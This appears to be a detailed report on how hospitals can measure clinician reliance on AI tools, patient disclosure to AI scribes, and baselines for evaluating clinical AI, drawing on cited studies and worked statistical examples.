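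An average can also hide the clinicians who barely edit their drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how much they edited into 175 moderate editors, 28 heavy editors and 4 who changed almost nothing. A hospital might start by looking at clinicians like those four, who may have unusually good drafts or may not be reading them.

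The hospital has to count errors to distinguish better drafts from weaker checking. A reviewer could compare a sample of drafts with the transcripts and work out what share of the mistakes the clinician corrected before signing. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the clinician has to notice something that isn't there. The audit takes reviewers' time, and the hospital has to keep transcripts of private conversations long enough to do it.

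### Trust questionnaires

A trust questionnaire takes only a few minutes, but Vinas and colleagues found that doctors' views of an AI may not predict how often they follow it.

The answers also depend on who receives the questionnaire. Sanmark and colleagues surveyed only clinicians who had used the scribe for at least three months and created more than 100 notes with it, which excluded those who had given up on it early. Of the 451 people surveyed, 177 replied, and 91.5 per cent of those wanted to keep using it. The reported questions covered time, stress, attention to patients and satisfaction, but not how carefully people read the drafts.

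Asking clinicians is more useful when a hospital wants to know why a number has changed. Feedback sessions during the German study revealed that some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then went back to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once for part of the study. From usage logs alone, this might have looked like distrust of the AI on difficult cases.

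### Sessions without AI and independent first reads

Scheduled sessions without AI measure unaided performance, as the colonoscopy studies did. The hospital has to choose the sessions, preferably at random. The German radiologists chose which examinations to read without AI, which left more cancers in that group, and Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis plan.

Much of the risk of these sessions falls on patients. If the German estimate of one extra cancer found per 1,000 women is right, a programme that switched its AI off for 10,000 women would find about 10 fewer cancers, though some of those might never have caused harm. The programme could also easily miss a 10 per cent loss of skill. At 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women, radiologists would find about 57, and chance alone would typically move that number by 7 or 8 in either direction.

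A hospital can measure how much clinicians rely on the AI by having them record their own reading of an image before the AI's marks appear, then comparing it with their final reading. Patients still benefit from the AI. The first reading takes extra time, but the hospital could limit that by requiring it for only a random tenth of images.

The German safety net partly works this way. The AI classed 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious, and the alert appeared in 2,233 of them because a radiologist had recorded an unsuspicious reading. Radiologists therefore picked up the other 44 per cent or so without prompting. They accepted the alert in 1,077 examinations. If the share picked up without prompting fell over time, radiologists might be leaving more of the search to the alert. The comparison would have to use a single version of the AI, because the developer updated the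 models three times during the study.

First reads can also be misleading, because a radiologist who knows that an alert will catch her mistakes may answer hastily. The German first reads were not fully independent of the AI, since the worklist already showed which examinations it had classified as normal.

### How many wrong outputs does a test need?

Routine care produces too few AI errors to measure error-catching well. Suppose an X-ray tool is wrong in 2 per cent of 1,000 cases, and radiologists accept 30 per cent of its wrong outputs. The hospital then has 20 natural errors, of which radiologists accept 6. The standard error of that acceptance rate, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

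√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent, so the hospital couldn't tell whether its radiologists catch nine errors in ten or only half of them. If ten radiologists shared the work, each would have seen about two errors. Someone would also have to find the 20 errors in the first place, perhaps by rereading all 1,000 X-rays.

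Halving the standard error takes four times as many errors.

| Wrong outputs | Routine cases needed, if 2% are wrong | Standard error of a 30% acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 10 points |
| 80 | 4,000 | 5 points |
| 320 | 16,000 | 2.6 points |

Detecting a change is even harder. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent in the share of wrong outputs that clinicians accept, the hospital would need about 93 wrong outputs in each period, before and after the change. Collecting them would take around 4,650 routine cases per period.

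In a seeded error test, the hospital deliberately adds errors to the AI's outputs. A set of 100 X-rays with 20 wrong outputs would measure one radiologist about as precisely as 1,000 routine cases measure the whole department. The other 80 outputs should be right, because otherwise a radiologist who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The errors need to include both false marks and missing marks, since a radiologist who is good at dismissing a false mark on a rib may still be bad at finding a tumour the AI didn't mark.

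Invented errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Matsumoto and colleagues acknowledge this about the false boxes they placed by hand. A hospital could instead use tumours that its own tool missed and that later scans or biopsies confirmed.

### Test images at airports

Airports have for years tested screeners during routine work with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The system tells the screener whether she found it, and the airport records her hit rate. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The average hit rate at the airport in the study was 88 per cent.

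A hit rate is only meaningful if the test images look real. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of these images, and their ratings imply that about 34 per cent of test images contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images showing the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with bags. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Hospitals have an advantage because they can make the tool appear to miss a tumour by hiding its correct mark, without altering the X-ray.

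Hospitals should be slower to copy the retraining rule. With only 20 planted errors, chance alone could explain why one radiologist caught 60 per cent and a colleague caught 75 per cent.

### Should a hospital plant errors in live care?

A hospital could plant errors in live care by showing doctors wrong AI outputs on real patients' X-rays and correcting them before the reports go out. It would be deliberately misleading a doctor about someone's diagnosis and relying on the correction to work every time. If a planted error was not corrected, a patient could miss treatment for a tumour or have a needless scan. The patient would gain little or nothing from the risk and would probably not know about it.

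Adding fictitious patients to the worklist is safer. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a study that added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The images came from real women, but the researchers gave each case a false name and number and blocked it from official reporting. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, and an ethics board had approved the study. Radiologists who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case learned then that it was a test. None reported recognising a planted case before that.

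The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed only 12 per cent. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rare cancer is in routine screening, since people who seldom find something become more willing to decide it isn't there. They suggest that hospitals could use planted cases for regular audits. They planted cancers rather than wrong AI outputs, but a hospital could do both by running its X-ray tool on candidate images and planting the ones the tool gets wrong.

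Fictitious patients still take up radiologists' time, so real patients wait a little longer. Staff also have to know that tests happen, even if they don't know when, because a radiologist who discovered a secret test might stop trusting the worklist, the AI or her managers.

The safest test is an offline set of images that radiologists read in protected time and that has no connection to any patient's care, but it is less realistic. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists did considerably better in the laboratory than in the clinic, and a test in which a fifth of the AI's outputs are wrong would probably put people on guard in the same way. Making errors as rare as in real life would remove that problem but would be impractical. At the laboratory readers' pace of about three hours per 100 cases, a set with 20 errors in 1,000 cases would take each radiologist around 30 hours. A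 hospital could instead repeat a shorter test each year, with new images of similar difficulty and the same share of errors, and focus more on whether radiologists' scores fall than on the scores themselves.

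## How does clinical AI change what patients disclose and expect?

A patient may tell her doctor less because software is recording the consultation. She may describe her symptoms to a chatbot before seeing a doctor, or instead of seeing one. She may also bring a chatbot's advice to the appointment, or follow her doctor's advice less readily because she knows AI had a part in it. Surveys suggest that a large minority of patients would hold back some sensitive facts from a recorded consultation. But most of the evidence is about what people say they would do rather than what they did.

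### When software records the consultation

Suppose a man who drinks heavily notices that the doctor's phone is recording and says he has a couple of beers at weekends. The AI scribe writes this down accurately, and the doctor prescribes a drug that is dangerous to combine with heavy drinking. Checking the draft note against the recording would not reveal the problem, because the two match.

Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had already had a visit with an AI scribe. For a routine physical examination, 63.1 per cent said the scribe would not change their behaviour. But 35.0 per cent said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8 per cent about sexual health and 51.5 per cent about illegal activity.

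The survey mixed questions about real visits with hypothetical ones, so these percentages don't measure how often patients withhold information. Someone who says she would censor herself about illegal drugs may never have taken any. The researchers found the patients through a commercial research app. The patients' average age was 37, and more than four in five had finished college. All of them had experience with a scribe, so the survey probably missed most of the people who refuse one, who may be the most likely to hold back.

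*Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) reports on 54 patients questioned in the waiting room of a fracture clinic in England. Sixteen (29.6 per cent) agreed that they would be less open about their concerns if AI were listening, and 24 (44.4 per cent) disagreed. Some fracture patients have sensitive information to disclose, such as that they broke a bone because they were drunk or because someone at home hit them. Only six of the 54 said they understood very well how such a tool works, which means many were predicting their reaction to something unfamiliar.

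*Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025) found similar distinctions among teenagers who were asked about a fictional "ScribeBot". They accepted it at a general check-up but were uncomfortable with it in conversations about mental health, sexual health and drugs. Some worried that their parents would see what they had said.

Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto in late 2024, after shadowing five of them. Seven described patients whose willingness to talk during visits seemed to depend on the AI scribe. One patient wanted it off even though his doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient was less worried about the data than about anyone else forming an opinion of him. Doctors can report only the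 reluctance they notice, so the interviews probably miss patients who quietly left something out.

Scribes may also help patients talk. Before the University of California, Davis introduced one, Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues asked patients about the way their doctors took notes, in *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*. In 23 per cent of the comments, patients complained that typing made the visit impersonal or distracted the doctor, and one patient felt they had to stop talking until the typing finished. Ten of the 17 Toronto doctors said the scribe helped them listen and engage, and one reported that patients with mental health problems felt more heard. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* points out that replacing a human note-taker with software also removes a stranger from the room, which may make intimate examinations easier.

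Clinicians can misjudge which patients will object to an AI scribe. One clinician in *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* expected patients with eating disorders to become less open and at first chose carefully whom to ask, but found that the scribe was not a barrier. Another would probably not use a scribe with patients who have delusions about listening devices, which seems sensible whatever the average effect on openness.

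A scribe could also affect patients by changing how doctors talk. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an NHS pilot in which some clinicians began to speak more explicitly so that the software would capture their reasoning. A GP said it had made them "a bit more robotic". Patients might find such a doctor clearer, or harder to confide in. The researchers interviewed staff and suppliers but no patients, so we don't know which.

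None of these studies compared what similar patients said with and without a scribe. They show that some patients are reluctant, and on which subjects, but not how much information doctors lose.

### Telling an AI instead of a clinician

People can leave out important symptoms even when they have nothing to hide. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, then decided what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

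Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model. After these conversations, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, although the groups did about equally well at deciding what to do.

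Part of the loss occurred because the models received incomplete information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that lacked important details. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. But at least as much seems to have gone wrong after the models replied. The models typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of which were right, and participants were not very good at picking out the right ones.

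Small differences in wording could change the advice a patient receives. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room, which could be fatal for a real patient.

The participants were healthy people acting out a script, and real patients might describe their own pain better, or worse if they were frightened. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. A hospital that uses AI to take histories before appointments could make it ask a fixed set of questions, which a general chatbot does not do. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people seeking advice alone than about those who give a history to a hospital's own tool.

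The study also can't measure the effect of embarrassment, because the participants had no secrets of their own in the scenarios. Supporters of AI interviews hope that a patient will find it easier to type that she takes drugs or has thought about suicide than to say it to someone's face, but she may not know who will read her answer. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), people who used general chatbots were unsure what was safe to share, and they often withheld critical clinical details or stopped using the chatbot.

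A hospital with an AI history-taking tool could test whether patients disclose more to it by having doctors ask some patients the same sensitive questions again. If patients regularly told the AI about problems they then denied to the doctor, doctors would be missing problems that the tool records. If patients often disclosed problems only to the doctor, a doctor who relied on the AI's summary without asking again would miss those problems.

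### Advice that patients know came from AI

Patients may discount good advice if they believe AI helped produce it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) describes two studies in which a total of 2,280 participants saw the same medical advice, attributed to a doctor, to AI or to a doctor working with AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, and they were less willing to follow it. This was true even when the advice was attributed to a doctor working with AI, which is how hospitals use most clinical AI.

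The participants judged advice to imaginary patients, so they risked nothing by rejecting it. *Compliance with medical recommendations depending on the use of artificial intelligence* (Soellner and Koenigstorfer, 2021) reports an older experiment with the same limitation. It asked 452 Americans to imagine a skin cancer diagnosis and say whether they intended to follow the recommended treatment. People with a real diagnosis and a doctor they have known for years may behave quite differently.

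The New York survey suggests that patients' comfort with AI depends on its task. 63.1 per cent were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, 42.7 per cent with it supporting treatment plans, and 30.1 per cent with it supporting diagnosis. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that patients who accept an AI scribe will also welcome AI that helps read X-rays.

Patients could come to harm by trusting the X-ray tool too little or too much. In one hypothetical case, a patient with a suspicious shadow on her lung skips the follow-up CT scan because she thinks a computer made a mistake. In another, a patient who hears that both a radiologist and an AI found her X-ray clear might feel so reassured that she ignores a worsening cough for months.

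Some patients also arrive with advice from a chatbot. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. A patient might bring a useful list of symptoms and questions. She might also have settled on a diagnosis and mention only the symptoms that fit it. Other patients might not come at all because a chatbot told them not to worry.

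We know more about whether patients like chatbots than about what they do afterwards. In *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, 292 urology patients tried a GPT-4 chatbot at the clinic in 2024. Most found its answers useful and understandable, and 53 per cent rated it above search engines at answering questions, although they thought urologists explained things more clearly. The paper cautions that patients may have given the answers they thought were expected, and it does not report whether using the chatbot changed how much they told their urologist.

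### What does an opt-out rate show?

The opt-out rate is the share of patients who refuse the tool when staff offer it. It is easy to collect if staff already record consent, but it depends heavily on what staff tell patients. Lawrence and colleagues showed patients two versions of a consent statement. When the statement described the scribe only briefly, 81.6 per cent agreed to its use. When it also covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 55.3 per cent agreed. A clinic that improved its explanations could therefore see refusals rise sharply even if patients' attitudes had not changed.

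Actual refusal rates can be far lower than surveys suggest. Godsey, Galloway and colleagues (2026), in *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital*, analysed the consent records of 9,522 patients at a Mayo Clinic hospital in Florida. The hospital had asked to use cameras and sensors in their rooms, which seems more intrusive than a scribe. Only 184 patients (1.9 per cent) refused or later withdrew consent, and another 213 (2.2 per cent) had no completed consent on record.

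These patients saw the form during admission, when they were ill and had other forms to complete. Godsey and colleagues warn that some may have agreed out of routine, or because they feared that refusing would affect their care, although the form said it would not. So a low opt-out rate doesn't prove that patients are comfortable. A patient who agrees to avoid annoying the doctor may then say less.

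Refusal rates also differed by race and age. Black patients refused more often (3.7 per cent) than white patients (1.7 per cent). Patients aged 18 to 44 refused more often (3.2 per cent) than those aged 75 or over (1.3 per cent), but the older group had more missing consents (3.3 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent). The age pattern may not hold elsewhere. In the English fracture clinic, people aged 60 and over were the most likely to prefer that doctors not use AI at all, though this was only 8 people out of 21.

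Some patients can't choose whether to be recorded. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, notes that emergency patients may be confused, close to death or on a ventilator. A junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* raised the same problem about patients with dementia or delirium. A hospital should count patients who can't choose, patients who refuse and patients nobody asked as three separate groups.

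Opt-out rates can also change because of events outside the hospital. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of AI, has published nine reasons for patients to refuse scribes. If advice like this spread, refusals might rise at every clinic in a region in the same month, regardless of what the clinics did. Earlier notice could also raise refusals, because some people who would agree while a doctor waits for an answer might refuse if they could decide at home. Patients in the focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to be told about a scribe before the visit so that they had time to think.

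Clinics could get a more specific signal by logging each time a patient asks the doctor to pause or stop the scribe. The patient has usually reached a subject she doesn't want recorded. The log should show only that she made the request, because naming the subject would record what she wanted left out.

### How do refusals distort the comparison?

Comparing notes from visits with and without an AI scribe can mislead as a test of whether the scribe makes patients withhold information. Patients who refuse recording may have more to hide, and that alone can make the notes differ.

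Suppose 1,000 patients visit a clinic, and 100 of them use illegal drugs and would tell their doctor so. Forty of those 100 refuse the AI scribe, as do 60 of the other 900. Everyone then answers the doctor honestly.

| | Visits | Patients who mention drug use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the scribe | 900 | 60 | 6.7% |
| Without the scribe | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All visits | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

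Nobody has withheld anything, although the scribe appears to have stopped most drug users from disclosing their use. The clinic can avoid this mistake by calculating the disclosure rate across all visits, including those where patients refused the scribe, and comparing it with the rate before it introduced the scribe. Other changes since then may also have affected the rate.

Doctors' choices can have the same effect. Some of the Toronto doctors did not offer the scribe at visits they expected to be sensitive, and clinicians in New York said they had a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike it. If the hospital studies only recorded visits, it will leave out many of the patients it most needs to know about.

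### Why can recorded disclosure rise when patients say no more?

How often a hospital's notes mention alcohol, depression or domestic violence depends on both what patients say and what someone writes down, so a rise doesn't by itself show that patients are disclosing more. If *d* is the share of patients with a problem who mention it, and *w* is the share of those mentions that reach the note, then *d* × *w* is the share of patients with the problem whose notes record it.

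Suppose 60 of every 100 heavy drinkers tell their doctor about their drinking, and busy doctors write it down 60 per cent of the time. The notes will show 36 heavy drinkers. If an AI scribe then records 90 per cent of what patients say, but ten of the 60 stop mentioning their drinking, the notes will show 45. That is a quarter more than before, even though a sixth fewer patients told their doctor.

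AI scribes seem to write more down than clinicians do. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, with one note in each pair written by a clinician and the other by AI from the same appointment. On a five-point scale, the AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56, compared with 3.94) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67, compared with 4.83). Both notes in a pair described the same conversation, so the difference in thoroughness cannot be due to patients disclosing more.

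A much larger study, *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026), compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts, in four groups matched by patients' age, sex, race and history of depression. GPT-4o scored each note from 0 to 10 for several kinds of symptoms of mental illness, including negative emotions such as fear and sadness.

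| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' mean score on a depression questionnaire | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mean length of note, in characters | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 | 7,489 |
| Mean score for negative emotions in the note | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Visits with a depression diagnosis code | 9% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
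| Visits with a diagnosis code, antidepressant or referral | 14% | 17% | 17% | 16% |

Patients in the four groups reported similar levels of depression on the questionnaire, yet the AI-written notes contained more symptoms. This is consistent with the AI scribe recording more of what patients would have said anyway. Note length can't fully explain the difference, because human scribes wrote the longest notes but recorded fewer symptoms than the AI. The AI may have included passing remarks about sleep or worry that a person would leave out. GPT-4o may also have inferred more symptoms from prose written by another language model. Or patients may actually have said more to doctors who were looking at them instead of a keyboard. The researchers had only the notes, so they couldn't tell which of these explanations was right.

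The extra detail did not lead to more treatment. After adjustment for patient differences, the odds of a diagnosis, antidepressant or referral were 17 per cent lower with an AI scribe than without one in the same period (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 28 per cent lower). Most of the gap was in diagnosis codes, and antidepressant prescriptions and referrals did not differ significantly on their own. Castro and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less active when software writes the note. If so, a patient could disclose low mood, have it recorded and still get no help.

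Refusals may also have affected these results. The researchers identified AI-scribed visits by recorded patient consent, so patients who refused could appear only in the comparison groups. Despite the matching, 17 per cent of patients in the AI group had a recent depression diagnosis, compared with 20 per cent of those seen without a scribe in the same period. Patients with depression may have been more likely to refuse, or doctors may have been less likely to ask them for consent.

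To separate *d* from *w*, a hospital needs to know what patients actually said. A reviewer could listen to recordings of a sample of consultations, but the hospital can't record patients who refuse, and those patients may behave differently if a researcher sits in the room instead.

### Surveys, later discoveries, adherence and complaints

The simplest way to find out whether patients withhold information is to ask them after the visit. The survey has to be anonymous, because a patient who kept something out of her medical record is unlikely to disclose it in a questionnaire that can be traced to her. It should ask about the visit she just had ("Was there anything you decided not to mention today?") rather than a hypothetical one. It should also go to patients whose visits had no AI scribe, because some patients withhold information anyway, and comparing the two groups would show whether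 more do so when a scribe is used.

The hospital would have to repeat the survey to detect a trend. If the share of patients who withheld something rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the hospital would need nearly 700 replies in each round for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. At UC Davis, about 21 per cent of the 9,171 patients who received the survey completed it. At that rate, each round would take about 3,300 invitations.

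Survey respondents may also be unrepresentative. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 48 per cent of respondents expected the scribe to improve their visits, 33 per cent were neutral and 19 per cent expected it to make them worse. However, 87 per cent were over 50, compared with about 45 per cent of the clinics' patients, and younger people were more sceptical. A rough reweighting by age raises the unfavourable share only from 19 to about 22 per cent, but it can't correct for sceptics of any age who deleted the email. Nor can it correct for the exclusion of patients who don't speak English, as the survey was only in English.

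Some omissions are discovered later, for example when a blood test reveals heavy drinking or a patient tells a nurse about a drug she didn't mention to the doctor. The hospital could sample these discoveries and check whether the fact should have come up in an earlier consultation. It would find only the omissions that someone eventually uncovered, often long afterwards, and some of those would not be the patient's doing. One Toronto doctor saw a patient with metastatic cancer and found that the scribe's note didn't mention the cancer, because doctor and patient both knew about it and neither had said it aloud.

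Adherence (whether patients follow the advice they get) is easier to measure. The hospital can count how many patients collect a prescription, or attend the CT scan that a radiologist recommended after the X-ray tool marked a shadow. Attendance is better evidence than a stated intention to attend. But patients also miss scans because they can't get time off work or have to wait too long. If attendance fell after the hospital began telling patients about the AI, it could test whether telling them was the cause by randomly varying when they are told, provided that everyone who has a right to know is still told.

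Complaints are the weakest measure of disclosure, because a patient who has kept something back has usually got what she wanted and has no reason to complain. They are more useful for explaining what bothers people. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026), a study of online posts, quotes a user who was uncomfortable about the recording of therapy sessions and declined. A clinic that received a few complaints like that could review how it asks for consent in therapy, but it couldn't tell from them how many other patients had agreed to be recorded and then said less.

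## What baseline should a change be compared with?

A hospital can compare what its clinicians do now with what they did before the AI tool arrived, what they would do now without it, what they did in their first weeks of using it, or a fixed standard of acceptable performance. The same result can look safe against one of these baselines and unsafe against another.

### Four baselines

Suppose a hospital tests its radiologists on chest X-rays with tumours that its AI tool fails to mark. A year after launch, with the tool running, the radiologists find 70 per cent of these tumours. The figures in this example are invented.

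| Baseline | Tumours found | How 70 per cent compares |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 80% | Ten points worse |
| Now, with the tool off | 75% | Five points worse |
| First weeks of use | 60% | Ten points better |
| Hospital's fixed minimum | 65% | Acceptable |

The ten-point fall in radiologists' detection rate since the tool was introduced has two parts. With the tool off, the rate is five points lower than it was before the tool, which could be due to deskilling or another cause, such as new staff. With the tool on, it is another five points lower, perhaps because radiologists search less when software is searching too.

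In this example, radiologists at first assumed that unmarked X-rays were clear, then became more careful after seeing the tool miss some tumours. If the hospital had started testing only at launch, it would therefore report an improvement. New users might equally be extra careful at first, in which case the normal effect of getting used to the tool would look like a decline.

"Practice now without the tool" can also mean either switching the tool off for radiologists who normally use it or finding similar radiologists who have never had it. The first comparison shows what difference the tool makes today. Only the second can show what months of using it have done, because radiologists who normally use the tool may keep the same habits when it is off.

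A fixed standard needs no historical data, but it can hide a large loss in someone who started well above it. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial by Pedersen and colleagues, one experienced endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 36.1 per cent of patients before using AI and 28.5 per cent after giving it up. A standard set at the experienced group's original average of 28.3 per cent would miss this fall of 7.6 points. Another endoscopist's rate changed little, from 11.6 to 9.4 per cent, but was far below average throughout. Chance or differences between patients could explain much of either result.

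A hospital needs the pre-tool baseline to find out whether clinicians have lost something, and the fixed standard to decide whether the loss is acceptable. It should collect the baseline first, because reconstructing it later may be impossible.

### Why are good baselines hard to get?

Hospitals have seldom recorded how thoroughly radiologists searched an X-ray or how much patients told their doctors. Colonoscopy records are often better. For example, the US Veterans Health Administration had a dashboard showing adenoma detection rates by facility and endoscopist, according to a trial listing on MedPath.

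The log often starts when the tool is introduced, because before then there is no AI output for clinicians to agree with. A hospital can partly solve this for an X-ray tool by running it on old images and comparing its output with the original reports. If the two matched in 78 per cent of cases when radiologists could not see the output, agreement of 80 per cent after launch would be no cause for alarm. Penda Health got similar information by running its tool in shadow mode. Using old data is harder with an ambient scribe, because most clinics have no recordings of consultations from before they introduced it.

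A tool can also change how staff record something they already measured. For example, an AI scribe may write down symptoms that a busy doctor would have left out. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) warn in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* that changes in recording can bias a comparison, particularly if they coincide with the intervention.

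Clinicians also differ widely. Before any of the Norwegian endoscopists used AI in the trial, the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm ranged from 11.6 to 46.2 per cent. If a few of the endoscopists with the highest detection rates left a department, its average would fall even if the others performed as before.

Other things may change at the same time as an AI tool arrives. A hospital short of radiologists might buy AI, switch to new viewing software in the same month and then have a busy winter, all of which could shorten reading times. Detection can also decline without AI. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that the adenoma detection rate at 97 Veterans facilities without AI devices fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent. The fall was small, but with more than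 227,000 colonoscopies, chance is an unlikely explanation. If those facilities had just bought AI, someone comparing the rates before and after might have attributed the fall to it.

People may also behave differently when they know someone is watching. If radiologists try harder at the start of a study and then forget about it, the baseline will be too high and the later figures will look like a decline. A hospital can reduce this problem by starting to record several months before launch, so that the novelty has time to wear off.

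### What if treatment changes the outcome?

Some AI tools predict events that clinicians can prevent, which makes it hard to judge from outcomes whether the predictions were right. Suppose a risk score flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. If nobody acted on the alerts, 50 of those 100 would deteriorate, along with 10 of the other 900.

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Doctors prevent 30 cases | Doctors prevent 10 cases |
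|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alerts that appear correct | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Deteriorations the score flagged | 83% | 67% | 80% |

The score is equally good in all three columns, but it appears least accurate when doctors make the best use of it. If doctors started to ignore alerts and so prevented 10 cases instead of 30, another 20 patients would deteriorate. A hospital that tracked only the score's apparent accuracy would mistake this behavioural drift for an improvement in the score.

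*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a tool whose true accuracy never changed. When the tool raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed share of correct alerts was wrong by about 65 per cent of its true value, and the observed share of bad outcomes that the tool had flagged was wrong by about 40 per cent.

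A hospital could withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and compare their outcomes with those of other patients. But this may put the chosen patients at risk once staff rely on the tool. The hospital could instead track whether patients do better overall, but if they didn't, it wouldn't know whether the tool was inaccurate, doctors distrusted it or the treatment didn't work.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the tool prevented and adding them back. They multiply the effect of treatment by the share of patients who receive it, before and after launch, and take the difference. Suppose that in the example, treatment lowers a patient's risk by 30 percentage points and the share of patients treated rises from 5 to 15 per cent. The tool then prevents 30 deteriorations per 1,000 patients. Adding those to the 20 observed among flagged patients gives the correct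 figure of 50.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. That estimate may be wrong if doctors choose to treat sicker patients for reasons that nobody recorded, and the hospital can't fully check whether this is happening. The method applies only to tools that make one prediction per patient about a yes-or-no outcome, and its accuracy has so far been supported only by simulations.

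Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, monitor only untreated patients, because treatment has not altered their outcomes. They compare patients with similar predicted risks, since untreated patients are mostly low-risk. This works if treatment decisions depend only on information in the data, or if any bias from unrecorded reasons stays constant over time. Behavioural drift could break the second condition, because doctors who come to trust a tool more may change which patients they leave untreated. Strong trust also leaves few untreated high-risk patients to learn from. Ansari and colleagues point out that the method became less effective in simulations as trust increased.

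Accuracy can also hold steady or rise while a model harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours therefore lose a treatment that would have helped them and die sooner, as the model predicted. The model now separates long from short survivors better than before, although its use has made patients worse off.

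The X-ray tool has less of this problem, because a tumour is there whatever the doctor does next. The hospital may still never learn about a tumour that nobody followed up.

### Which designs can isolate the tool's effect?

Each of the main designs depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the tool.

| Design | What the hospital compares | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
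| Interrupted time series | Results after launch with a continuation of the earlier trend | The trend would have continued, and nothing else relevant changed at launch |
| Staggered introduction | Changes at sites with the tool and at sites still waiting | Both groups of sites would have changed alike without it |
| Randomised access | Sites, clinicians or patients given the tool at random and the rest | There are enough of them for chance differences to even out, and the tool doesn't affect the rest |
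| Withdrawal | Results before, during and after use | Nothing else changed over time, and any lasting effect is still there when the hospital measures it |

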